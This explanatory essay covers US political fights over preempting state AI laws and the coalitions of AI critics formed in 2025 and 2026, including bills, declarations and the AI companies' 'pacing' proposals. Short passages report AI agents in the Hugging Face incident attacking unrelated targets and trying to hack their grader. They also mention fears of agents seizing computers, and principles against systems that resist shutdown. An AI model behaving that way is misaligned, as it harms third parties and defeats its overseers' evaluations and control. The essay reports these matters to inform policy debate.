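As part of a large budget bill, the House proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that limited or regulated AI, including existing ones. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, states had nearly 100 AI laws in force and were considering nearly 1,000 more. Supporters wanted to spare companies from following different rules in different states. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of large technology companies, including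 Microsoft and Meta. The White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it.

The Senate version tied the moratorium to $500 million of new broadband money. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans did not want to risk those grants, and some thought their own states had good AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, concerned about state laws on privacy and children's safety online, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's sponsor. Under the compromise, the moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

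In November, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, but this attempt also failed. More than 290 state lawmakers from both parties had objected (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). A bipartisan group of state attorneys general had also objected, warning about scams, chatbots that feed users' delusions, and AI tools that behave inappropriately with children (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025).

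President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December. While the order was still a proposal, Matsui (2025) and other House members complained that it would threaten states' federal funding to make them stop enforcing those laws. A president can't repeal a state law by order, and Jones (2026), in *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations*, called Trump's order "fairly weak" without action by Congress.

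### A different law for everyone to protect

The moratorium's opponents had little in common politically. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes both the Teamsters union and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. The committee's second list, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, includes the conservative Heritage Foundation, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general.

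Many opponents named specific state laws or powers they did not want to lose. Most of the examples below come from those two lists. The child-safety example comes from a 77-group letter that Common Sense Media (2025) and Encode, a co-sponsor of California's SB 1047, helped organise. The last example comes from a whistleblowers' letter that Transparency International U.S. (2025) published.

| Opponent | What it wanted states to be able to do |
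|---|---|
| Child-safety groups | Restrict sexualised AI companions and social media recommendations |
| Data & Society, a research institute | Prevent discrimination in government programmes and regulate landlords' use of algorithms to set rents |
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Give people redress when an AI system denies them health care |
| 260 state lawmakers | Protect artists and patients, and tell consumers more about AI |
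| American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group | Hear lawsuits over injuries, fraud and discrimination |
| Encode | Respond to deepfake pornography and fraud |
| Whistleblowers and their supporters | Protect employees who report dangers |

These groups could oppose federal limits without agreeing on what AI is or how capable it will become, which made this an easy case of what Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement. They also didn't have to decide whose problem was most urgent, as they would have if they were writing a law together.

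The best evidence that the two groups of critics worked together is Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter to congressional leaders about the defence bill. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, gathered more than 250 signatories, according to its *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). The signatories included the AI Now Institute and DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, as well as Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI, which both campaign on catastrophic risk. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the service employees' union SEIU also signed.

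One sentence of the letter lists unfair rents, civil rights violations, cyberattacks and help making biological weapons. Gebru had denounced the 2023 pause letter largely because of how it described AI. Her institute could sign this one more easily because the signatories did not mention superintelligence or digital minds. Even their most extreme examples were things people might do with AI, so nobody had to believe that AI could escape human control to sign the letter.

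Most signatories worked mainly on present harms or on other causes. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which organised the two public appeals of 2023, did not sign. The Future of Life Institute campaigned against preemption separately, and another safety-focused group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), publicised the letters from whistleblowers and state lawmakers. ARI also cited a poll in which Americans opposed adding preemption to the defence bill by three to one, though the poll was conducted by the Institute for Family Studies, which also opposed preemption.

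Some catastrophic-risk advocates did argue from present harms. In their letter, the whistleblowers described Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges in a lawsuit that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs, but the whistleblowers wrote that the law would not have protected an employee who reported them outside the company. One signatory was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence. The same protection could cover reports of danger to children and reports that a model is evading its supervisors.

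### What would the states' defenders accept in exchange?

Several opponents of the 2025 moratorium left room for compromise. Anthropic's Dario Amodei objected that it lacked a clear plan for a federal response. The 77 groups in the child-safety coalition similarly complained that Congress would remove state laws without adding federal protections. EFF, the civil-liberties group, asked Congress not to preempt "stronger" state laws, a request that would still allow a national minimum.

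Americans for Prosperity (2026) and several allies asked Congress in January to preempt state AI laws temporarily while it worked out a national approach. The signatories included Neil Chilson, who had earlier opposed an "FDA for algorithms". In March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute replied that a federal framework with preemption but "without meaningful guardrails" was not serious, which suggests he might consider one with guardrails.

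Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made a more substantial offer in June 2026. Their draft would have had licensed auditors check large frontier developers twice a year. According to Roll Call, these companies would also have had to explain publicly how they assessed and managed catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost a company up to $1 million a day.

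In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how AI models are developed, but not how people use them. It would have overridden a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, part of another California law on watermarks, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal replacements.

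On paper, catastrophic-risk advocates would have gained much, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require no outside audits and have much lower fines than the federal bill. Near-term-harm advocates would have lost the training-data law but kept most rules on hiring, housing and policing. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that states could also have continued enforcing laws on civil rights, labour, copyright and consumer privacy.

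Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters and Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft. Campaigners from both groups of critics mostly refused the trade. ARI had begun running ads against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts before the draft came out. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He pointed out that states had done far more for child safety and consumers.

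Steinhauser's point is partly unfair, since the draft would have left most such laws alone. Demand Progress exaggerated more in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, which described the draft as a federal ban on regulating AI. But opponents had some reason to doubt that the exemption for laws on use would hold. Suppose a state bans chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. If a company had to retrain its model to comply, its lawyers might argue that the state was really regulating development. The company might well lose, because the draft covered only laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, but the case could last for much of the three years.

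The speed of AI development gave both groups another reason to dislike a three-year freeze. Amodei had written in 2025 that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. The groups that Demand Progress organised complained that the freeze would come just as the technology was moving fastest. They also denied that state laws formed a patchwork, saying that states had coordinated their few regulatory laws. This is mostly right for frontier models, as New York had amended the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53.

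Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described the draft as the best chance yet of significant federal action, but it drew opposition from industry as well as from unions and civil-society groups. In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill kept the audits and incident reports and would set uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

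The September Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws, as Stan reported. Someone who fears extinction might value that blocking power more than any existing state law, but it would do little to make up for the loss of a state discrimination law for someone worried about biased hiring software. An offer like this is therefore more likely to divide the two groups than a moratorium that gives neither anything.

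### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Technology investors also tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), wants a single federal law to preempt state AI laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million.

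Public First, the main network on the safety side, wants binding rules for frontier developers and supports candidates from both parties. Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit arm $40 million, and ARI's Brad Carson speaks for the network. Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, are closer to the advocates who focus on near-term harms. They think the main problem is who controls AI, and they want candidates to see the industry's money as a liability. Their backers include technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

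By 6 November, the industry's super PACs had reported spending $27.9 million, and its opponents' super PACs had reported $44.4 million. Some of the opponents' money came from Anthropic and its staff, so advocates focused on near-term harms who distrust the company might not welcome Public First as an ally. Gage found no election spending by the faction she calls "AI Ethics", which is probably the closest of her six factions to Gebru and Bender.

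Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage says it picked. Public First's Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, but most of its Republicans lost. Every candidate Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election also lost. Gage counts eleven of these defeats, though Jon Husted of Ohio was on both groups' lists.

Party probably explains these results better than money does. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. In Florida's 25th district, for example, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future won and a Republican backed by Public First lost.

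Observers disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, from The Information, attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but a voter can say that about several issues even if none of them changed their vote. The local results are easier to interpret, since voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

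Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). All three are present-day concerns, although people worried about catastrophe had supplied much of the campaign money.

By 17 November, Democrats had won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44. They take control of both chambers in January 2027. In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) concludes that the result upended Republican plans to preempt state laws, but some Democrats may still want a bargain. Trahan, who co-wrote the June offer, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters had backed. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect that pressure to deliver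 will divide the party, which had little agreement on AI policy when it won.

Hashim predicts that early in 2027 Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption of state laws. With 55 senators, Democrats would need five Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump would have to sign the bill. Those Republicans may insist on some limits on state AI laws. Advocates worried about catastrophic risk would then have to decide whether to accept those limits in exchange for the government approval of models that many have wanted since 2023.

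## Which demands have both sides signed since 2025, and for what reasons?

Opponents of preemption only had to agree that states should keep their power to regulate. Since October 2025, critics with very different worries about AI have also jointly called for new restrictions, first in a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence and then in a longer list of principles. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez combined many of the same worries in a bill to stop construction of AI data centres. These efforts have often done more to unite left and right than to unite people worried about near-term harms with those worried about catastrophic risks.

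### A prohibition in 30 words

The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reproduces its single sentence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in". The 2023 extinction statement had not asked for any policy.

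The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) gives the institute's reasons in a separate paragraph, which describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It lists people's loss of economic usefulness and power, their loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity, risks to national security, and extinction. Critics had complained that the 2023 pause letter ignored social justice, and this list is broader. But it covers only harms that superintelligence might cause later, not those that existing programs have already caused, such as a biased program rejecting a worker.

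More than 1,000 people had signed by the launch, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000. Among the signers, the institute highlighted the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, eight Nobel laureates, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and politicians and media figures from both sides. The signers included Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in President Trump's first term, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

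None of the people the institute highlighted is best known for criticising AI's present harms. The list is therefore good evidence that fear of superintelligence crosses party lines, but not that the two groups of critics have reconciled. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the extinction statement, are also missing from it. They had more reason not to sign this one, because it asked governments to forbid what their companies were trying to build.

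The wording does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how the public would give its approval, such as by a vote or a poll. It sets no compute threshold or other test for when a developer must stop, and it gives nobody the job of enforcing the ban. These gaps made the statement easier to sign. Someone with Nick Bostrom's view of superintelligence can hope that research will one day satisfy the conditions, while someone with Eliezer Yudkowsky's view can be confident that current methods never will. Bannon, who wants to cut China off from American technology, did not have to endorse a treaty with China. Cass Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements leave the reasons open, but the signers left much of the result open too.

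People who think superintelligence is a fantasy have a reason not to sign a call to ban it. If Timnit Gebru signed, she would be asking governments to ban something she thinks companies can't build, and would be supporting the companies' claim that they can. If she is right, the ban also wouldn't stop the companies from doing anything. AI's progress since 2023 has weakened this objection.

Someone who wants a stricter ban could object that the Statement would let companies keep training more capable models until somebody decides that the next one would be superintelligent, which might be too late. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute set the training limits in their 2025 draft treaty so low for this reason. But such a treaty is one way to carry out the Statement's prohibition, so someone who favors the treaty could think the Statement too weak and still sign it.

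### Thirty-three principles

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is much longer, with 33 principles under five headings. The Future of Life Institute announced it on 4 March. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, listed faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive groups among its backers. According to the Declaration's website, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed it. The signers include Bengio, Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

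The table sorts the principles by the kind of harm they mainly address. Some could reasonably go in a different row.

| Mainly about | Number | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 6 | Humans stay in control; no superintelligence until the Statement's two conditions are met; off-switches for powerful systems; no systems that can copy or improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction; outside review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control; no irreversible loss of humanity's choices about its future |
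| Present harms | 15 | No AI monopolies; widely shared gains; AI that solves real problems; protection of family and community ties; no exploitation of children's emotional attachment; healthy child development; mental-health testing of chatbots before release; labels on AI-generated content; AI that identifies itself as AI; no addictive design; freedom of speech, religion and association; control over personal data; no exploitation of data about people's emotions; AI that does not enfeeble its users; professional duties for AI used in medicine, law, finance or therapy |
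| Both | 12 | People able to understand and override AI; honest claims about what AI can do; democratic support for major changes to society; no bailouts or exemptions from oversight; trustworthy AI; no legal personhood for AI; no use of AI to escape liability; liability for developers and deployers; criminal penalties for some executives; independent safety standards; no undue industry influence over the rules; explanations when AI causes harm |

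The third row probably shows the strongest common ground, because most of its principles are about holding companies responsible. The principle on criminal penalties covers executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children or for catastrophes. A parent and someone worried about extinction could support it for separate reasons, without having to accept each other's forecasts. Chatbot testing has a similar advantage. The Declaration compares it to drug testing, which the AI Now Institute had studied as a model for AI.

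The 33 principles do not mention discrimination, environmental damage, or the low-paid workers who label data and review violent content. These are among the top concerns of near-term-harm advocates. Conservatives also campaign against the present harms that the Declaration does cover, such as chatbots that manipulate children or displace faith communities. The drafters may have had to leave out race and climate to include people like Bannon, or they may simply have had other priorities.

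The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, backed only the "spirit" of the principles and published its own statement alongside them. It affirmed all five headings but added that work must be central to any AI policy and that AI must not lead to discriminatory outcomes. It also warned against accepting AI adoption as inevitable and wanted people to recognise the technology's limitations. Gebru and Emily Bender had made similar points against the pause letter, but the institute could add them without denouncing the principles.

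Many of the principles are loose enough to suit people who disagree about economics. Everyone who signed wants to avoid AI monopolies, but the Declaration leaves open whether governments should break up companies, regulate their prices or help new competitors. "Shared broadly" could mean higher taxes, higher wages or cheaper products. On a few points, though, the Declaration is stricter than the Statement. It opposes building systems that can improve themselves autonomously, and unlike the ban on superintelligence, this principle includes no conditions for lifting it.

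The Declaration's website also reports a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 73% wanted to protect children from manipulative AI and 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. Voters apparently don't see the two causes as rivals, which fits the experiments on catastrophic headlines. But it is easy to tell a pollster that superintelligence should be proven safe, and the poll doesn't show what voters would give up for that safety.

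### A coalition and an assembly

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate body of more than 50 organisations on four continents. Its five founders include Anthony Aguirre, who organised the pause letter, and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. Project Liberty sits on the steering committee with the Future of Life Institute, the investment and philanthropy firm Omidyar and others. Members include Americans for Responsible Innovation, which focuses on safety, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose founder, Marc Rotenberg, has stressed the harm AI is already doing.

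The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Besides coordinating policy, it plans to test campaign messages, work with countries other than the United States and China, create demand for better products and design AI systems that are safe, open and fair. This programme suits people who want to redirect AI more than those who want to stop it. The plan for open systems could also revive the dispute over freely downloadable models that arose over licensing and SB 1047.

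Many advocates focused on AI's near-term harms already had their own alliance. In 2025 more than 90 groups working on labour, consumer protection, economic justice and the environment launched the People's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute presented this as a response to the White House's plan, which it said the industry had written. These groups had set out to oppose the Trump administration, so an alliance that included Bannon would have been awkward for many of them.

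The Future of Life Institute brought Bannon and Sanders together at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026), a preview of the event, reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears, was due to appear, along with the president of the American Federation of Teachers, a Catholic archbishop, an evangelical leader and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. Another speaker, Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety, a trade Congress may well offer them.

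Sanders and Bannon agreed about the AI industry. Sanders challenged the heads of AI companies to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want strict rules, and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". They disagreed about China, Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" China from American AI before turning to regulation at home.

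They also disagreed about who should act. Sanders was about to introduce a bill, but Bannon thought Congress would take too long and told the audience, "This is going to have to be executive action" (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Executive action would depend on Trump, who told the United Nations a week later that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The assembly's speakers didn't have to resolve any of this, because nobody asked them to approve a common plan.

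### What would lift the data-centre moratorium?

Sanders had already introduced a different bill in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met the conditions below and expressly ended the moratorium.

| Subject | What the later laws would have to ensure |
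|---|---|
| AI products | The federal government approves them before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or the future of humanity |
| Work and wealth | Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the companies' wealth |
| New or upgraded data centres | They do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment; affected communities can reject them; they receive no subsidies and create union jobs |

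The first condition would in effect require Congress to license AI products. One approval process would cover both civil rights and the future of humanity, so each group of critics would get the review it wants. The bill's opening findings also reflect both groups' concerns. They quote the 2023 pause letter, the Statement on Superintelligence and Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes people out, and they mention a data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

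The conditions are better read as a list of what the sponsors would bargain for than as literal requirements. Taken literally, they are extremely demanding, since almost any large building adds something to climate change and nobody knows how to guarantee that AI displaces no workers. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them, because one Congress can't bind the next.

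Food & Water Watch's *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026) makes the environmental and consumer case, blaming data centres for higher electricity rates, heavy water use, lost farmland and climate change. It doesn't mention superintelligence. The group doubts whether the industry can ever operate acceptably, which suggests that it might oppose lifting the moratorium even after Congress had passed strict AI laws. More than 230 organisations asked Congress for a national moratorium in December 2025, but their letter came three months before Sanders introduced his bill, so it doesn't show that they support the bill's conditions on AI products.

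Local campaigns give the bill a base of support that the Statement lacks. More than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums by March, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Attending a council meeting about a building next to your home is much easier than campaigning against a training run.

The bill would also prohibit exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Sanders is therefore closer to Bannon on chips than their speeches suggested, since both would stop sales to China for now. But Sanders's ban would also apply to American allies without such laws, and it would stop applying to China if China adopted them.

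### Should people who fear extinction support it?

For someone worried about catastrophe, the moratorium would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could still train models in their existing data centres. Ho and colleagues estimated that methods improve about sixfold a year, which would partly make up for the missing chips. The moratorium would still matter if companies had been planning to increase their computing power several times over on top of these improvements.

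Formal positions on the bill from catastrophic-risk organisations are hard to find, but individual writers disagree about whether to join the backlash against data centres. The blogger Andy Masley is very worried about advanced AI and has spent much effort correcting exaggerated claims about data centres' environmental impact. He thinks the backlash could get more people to think seriously about AI, but doubts that the backlash by itself will make AI safer. He describes these opinions as speculative.

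The LessWrong post *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* recommends an alliance anyway. Its author does not think a moratorium is good policy, but could tolerate "bits and pieces" of one if it strengthened the movement against AI and gave safety advocates a say in it. This plan depends on people who joined because of their electricity bills staying to support a law on superintelligence. If companies paid for their own power stations and bills stopped rising, some of those allies would have what they wanted and could easily leave.

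Election campaigns have made such an alliance harder. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* argues that safety advocates are too few to build a mass movement alone. But in a North Carolina primary, a super PAC led by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, the candidate Sanders had endorsed. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, ran for Congress against Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

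Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticises the bill's design, pointing out that it would cover many ordinary data centres. A site counts as an AI data centre if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses certain kinds of liquid cooling. Many sites that run company databases or cloud services would qualify, and AI made up only about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025. The objection is strong for someone who wants to stop frontier training but weak for a neighbour worried about water, because data centres need cooling whatever they compute.

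Asterisk also notes that Sanders put AI safety last among his reasons, after the environment, electricity costs and jobs, but his emphasis varies. His office's *Yes, We Need a Moratorium on Data Center Construction*, from February, starts with land, water and electricity, but a month later his office introduced the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez made a similar adjustment in June. Her House version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), keeps the phrase "the future of humanity", but her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) replaces it with "long-term economic and social stability" when summarizing the bill's safeguards. Supporters can thus read the same condition as protection from extinction or from unemployment.

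Opponents of the bill see this flexibility as a fault. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar accuses the sponsors of starting with a moratorium and then collecting unrelated anxieties to justify it. They may have, but legislators often win votes by giving different people different reasons for the same measure. A more serious problem is that stopping construction might not address all of those anxieties. It would clearly address concerns about local water use, but an employer could still use biased hiring software that runs in an existing data centre.

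Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) makes a related point from the left. It calls for democratic control over how AI develops and argues that data-centre moratoria won't produce it. Sanders would presumably reply that a halt gives Congress time and a reason to create that control. The outcome would depend on whether support for the halt outlasted opposition to it, and companies with money tied up in unfinished data centres would press hard for an early end.

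### When somebody has to write the law

None of these alliances has yet had to negotiate the text of a law. The Statement and the Declaration are not bills. The data-centre moratorium is, but Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez did not need Bannon's agreement to write it, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists 15 House sponsors, all Democrats. The bill also leaves the hardest drafting for later, because it describes what future AI laws must achieve without setting out the rules. The coalition behind California's SB 53, by contrast, had to decide whether to accept particular fines and deadlines.

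The best test so far is a second bill, which would make the Statement's demand law. On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need approval to deploy advanced systems.

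In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar had to settle questions that the Statement left open, and they mostly chose the stricter answer. Their ban is permanent, whereas the Statement would let scientists and the public lift its ban. They also defined superintelligence much more broadly, to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Statement's definition requires AI to be far better than everyone at nearly everything. Depending on how officials read "broad range", the bill might ban models that companies already sell. When OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, its president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

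A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Several employees of AI companies still endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes one of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Someone with that view could sign the Statement hoping scientists would eventually make superintelligence safe, but Cerón Uribe backed a permanent ban because he did not think people should take the risk.

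The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, did not endorse the superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, said that they "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). He did not ask Congress to reject the bill, and three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. He and Sanders therefore both wanted limits that would bind China as well as the United States, but they disagreed about how much domestic law should forbid.

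## Why did the AI companies' 2026 calls for a slowdown draw criticism from both sides?

In 2026 some of the AI companies that critics had wanted to slow down began calling for a slowdown themselves, which they called pacing. Critics who distrust the industry objected that the companies would be supervising themselves. Many people who worry about catastrophe thought the proposed slowdown was far too short. Several of these critics still supported parts of the companies' proposals.

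### From a July letter to a delayed training run

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) (count from Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

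Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it had 1,224 signatures by the next day, and quotes a breakdown from the first evening, when 546 signatories worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including its AI lab DeepMind. That was about 10% of the Anthropic employees listed on LinkedIn, but only 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories were a small but unusually senior minority of the staff.

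Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

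He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Those governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

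Within hours, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026).

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, he outlined a federal law. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (passage quoted in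 StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build it first, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

### The measures, and one that Amodei did not choose

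Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of the proposed law. Its main measures are these:

| Measure | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents |
| Mandatory testing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models |
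| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the access of employees check that a company's safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes |
| Power to block | The government can stop the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure |
| Waiting period | For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models; an agency could extend the wait substantially |

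The waiting period is the least familiar of these. A company that finishes a better model can immediately use it to help develop the next one, which may arrive sooner and speed up the one after that. Amodei wanted to prevent the extreme case, in which models design their successors without human involvement or understanding. He compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. During the wait, people could study the new model before it changed anything else.

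Somebody would still have to decide which models count as "significantly" more capable. Margaret Mitchell raised a similar problem in 2023, when she asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. This one should be easier to settle, because the new model already exists and people can test it.

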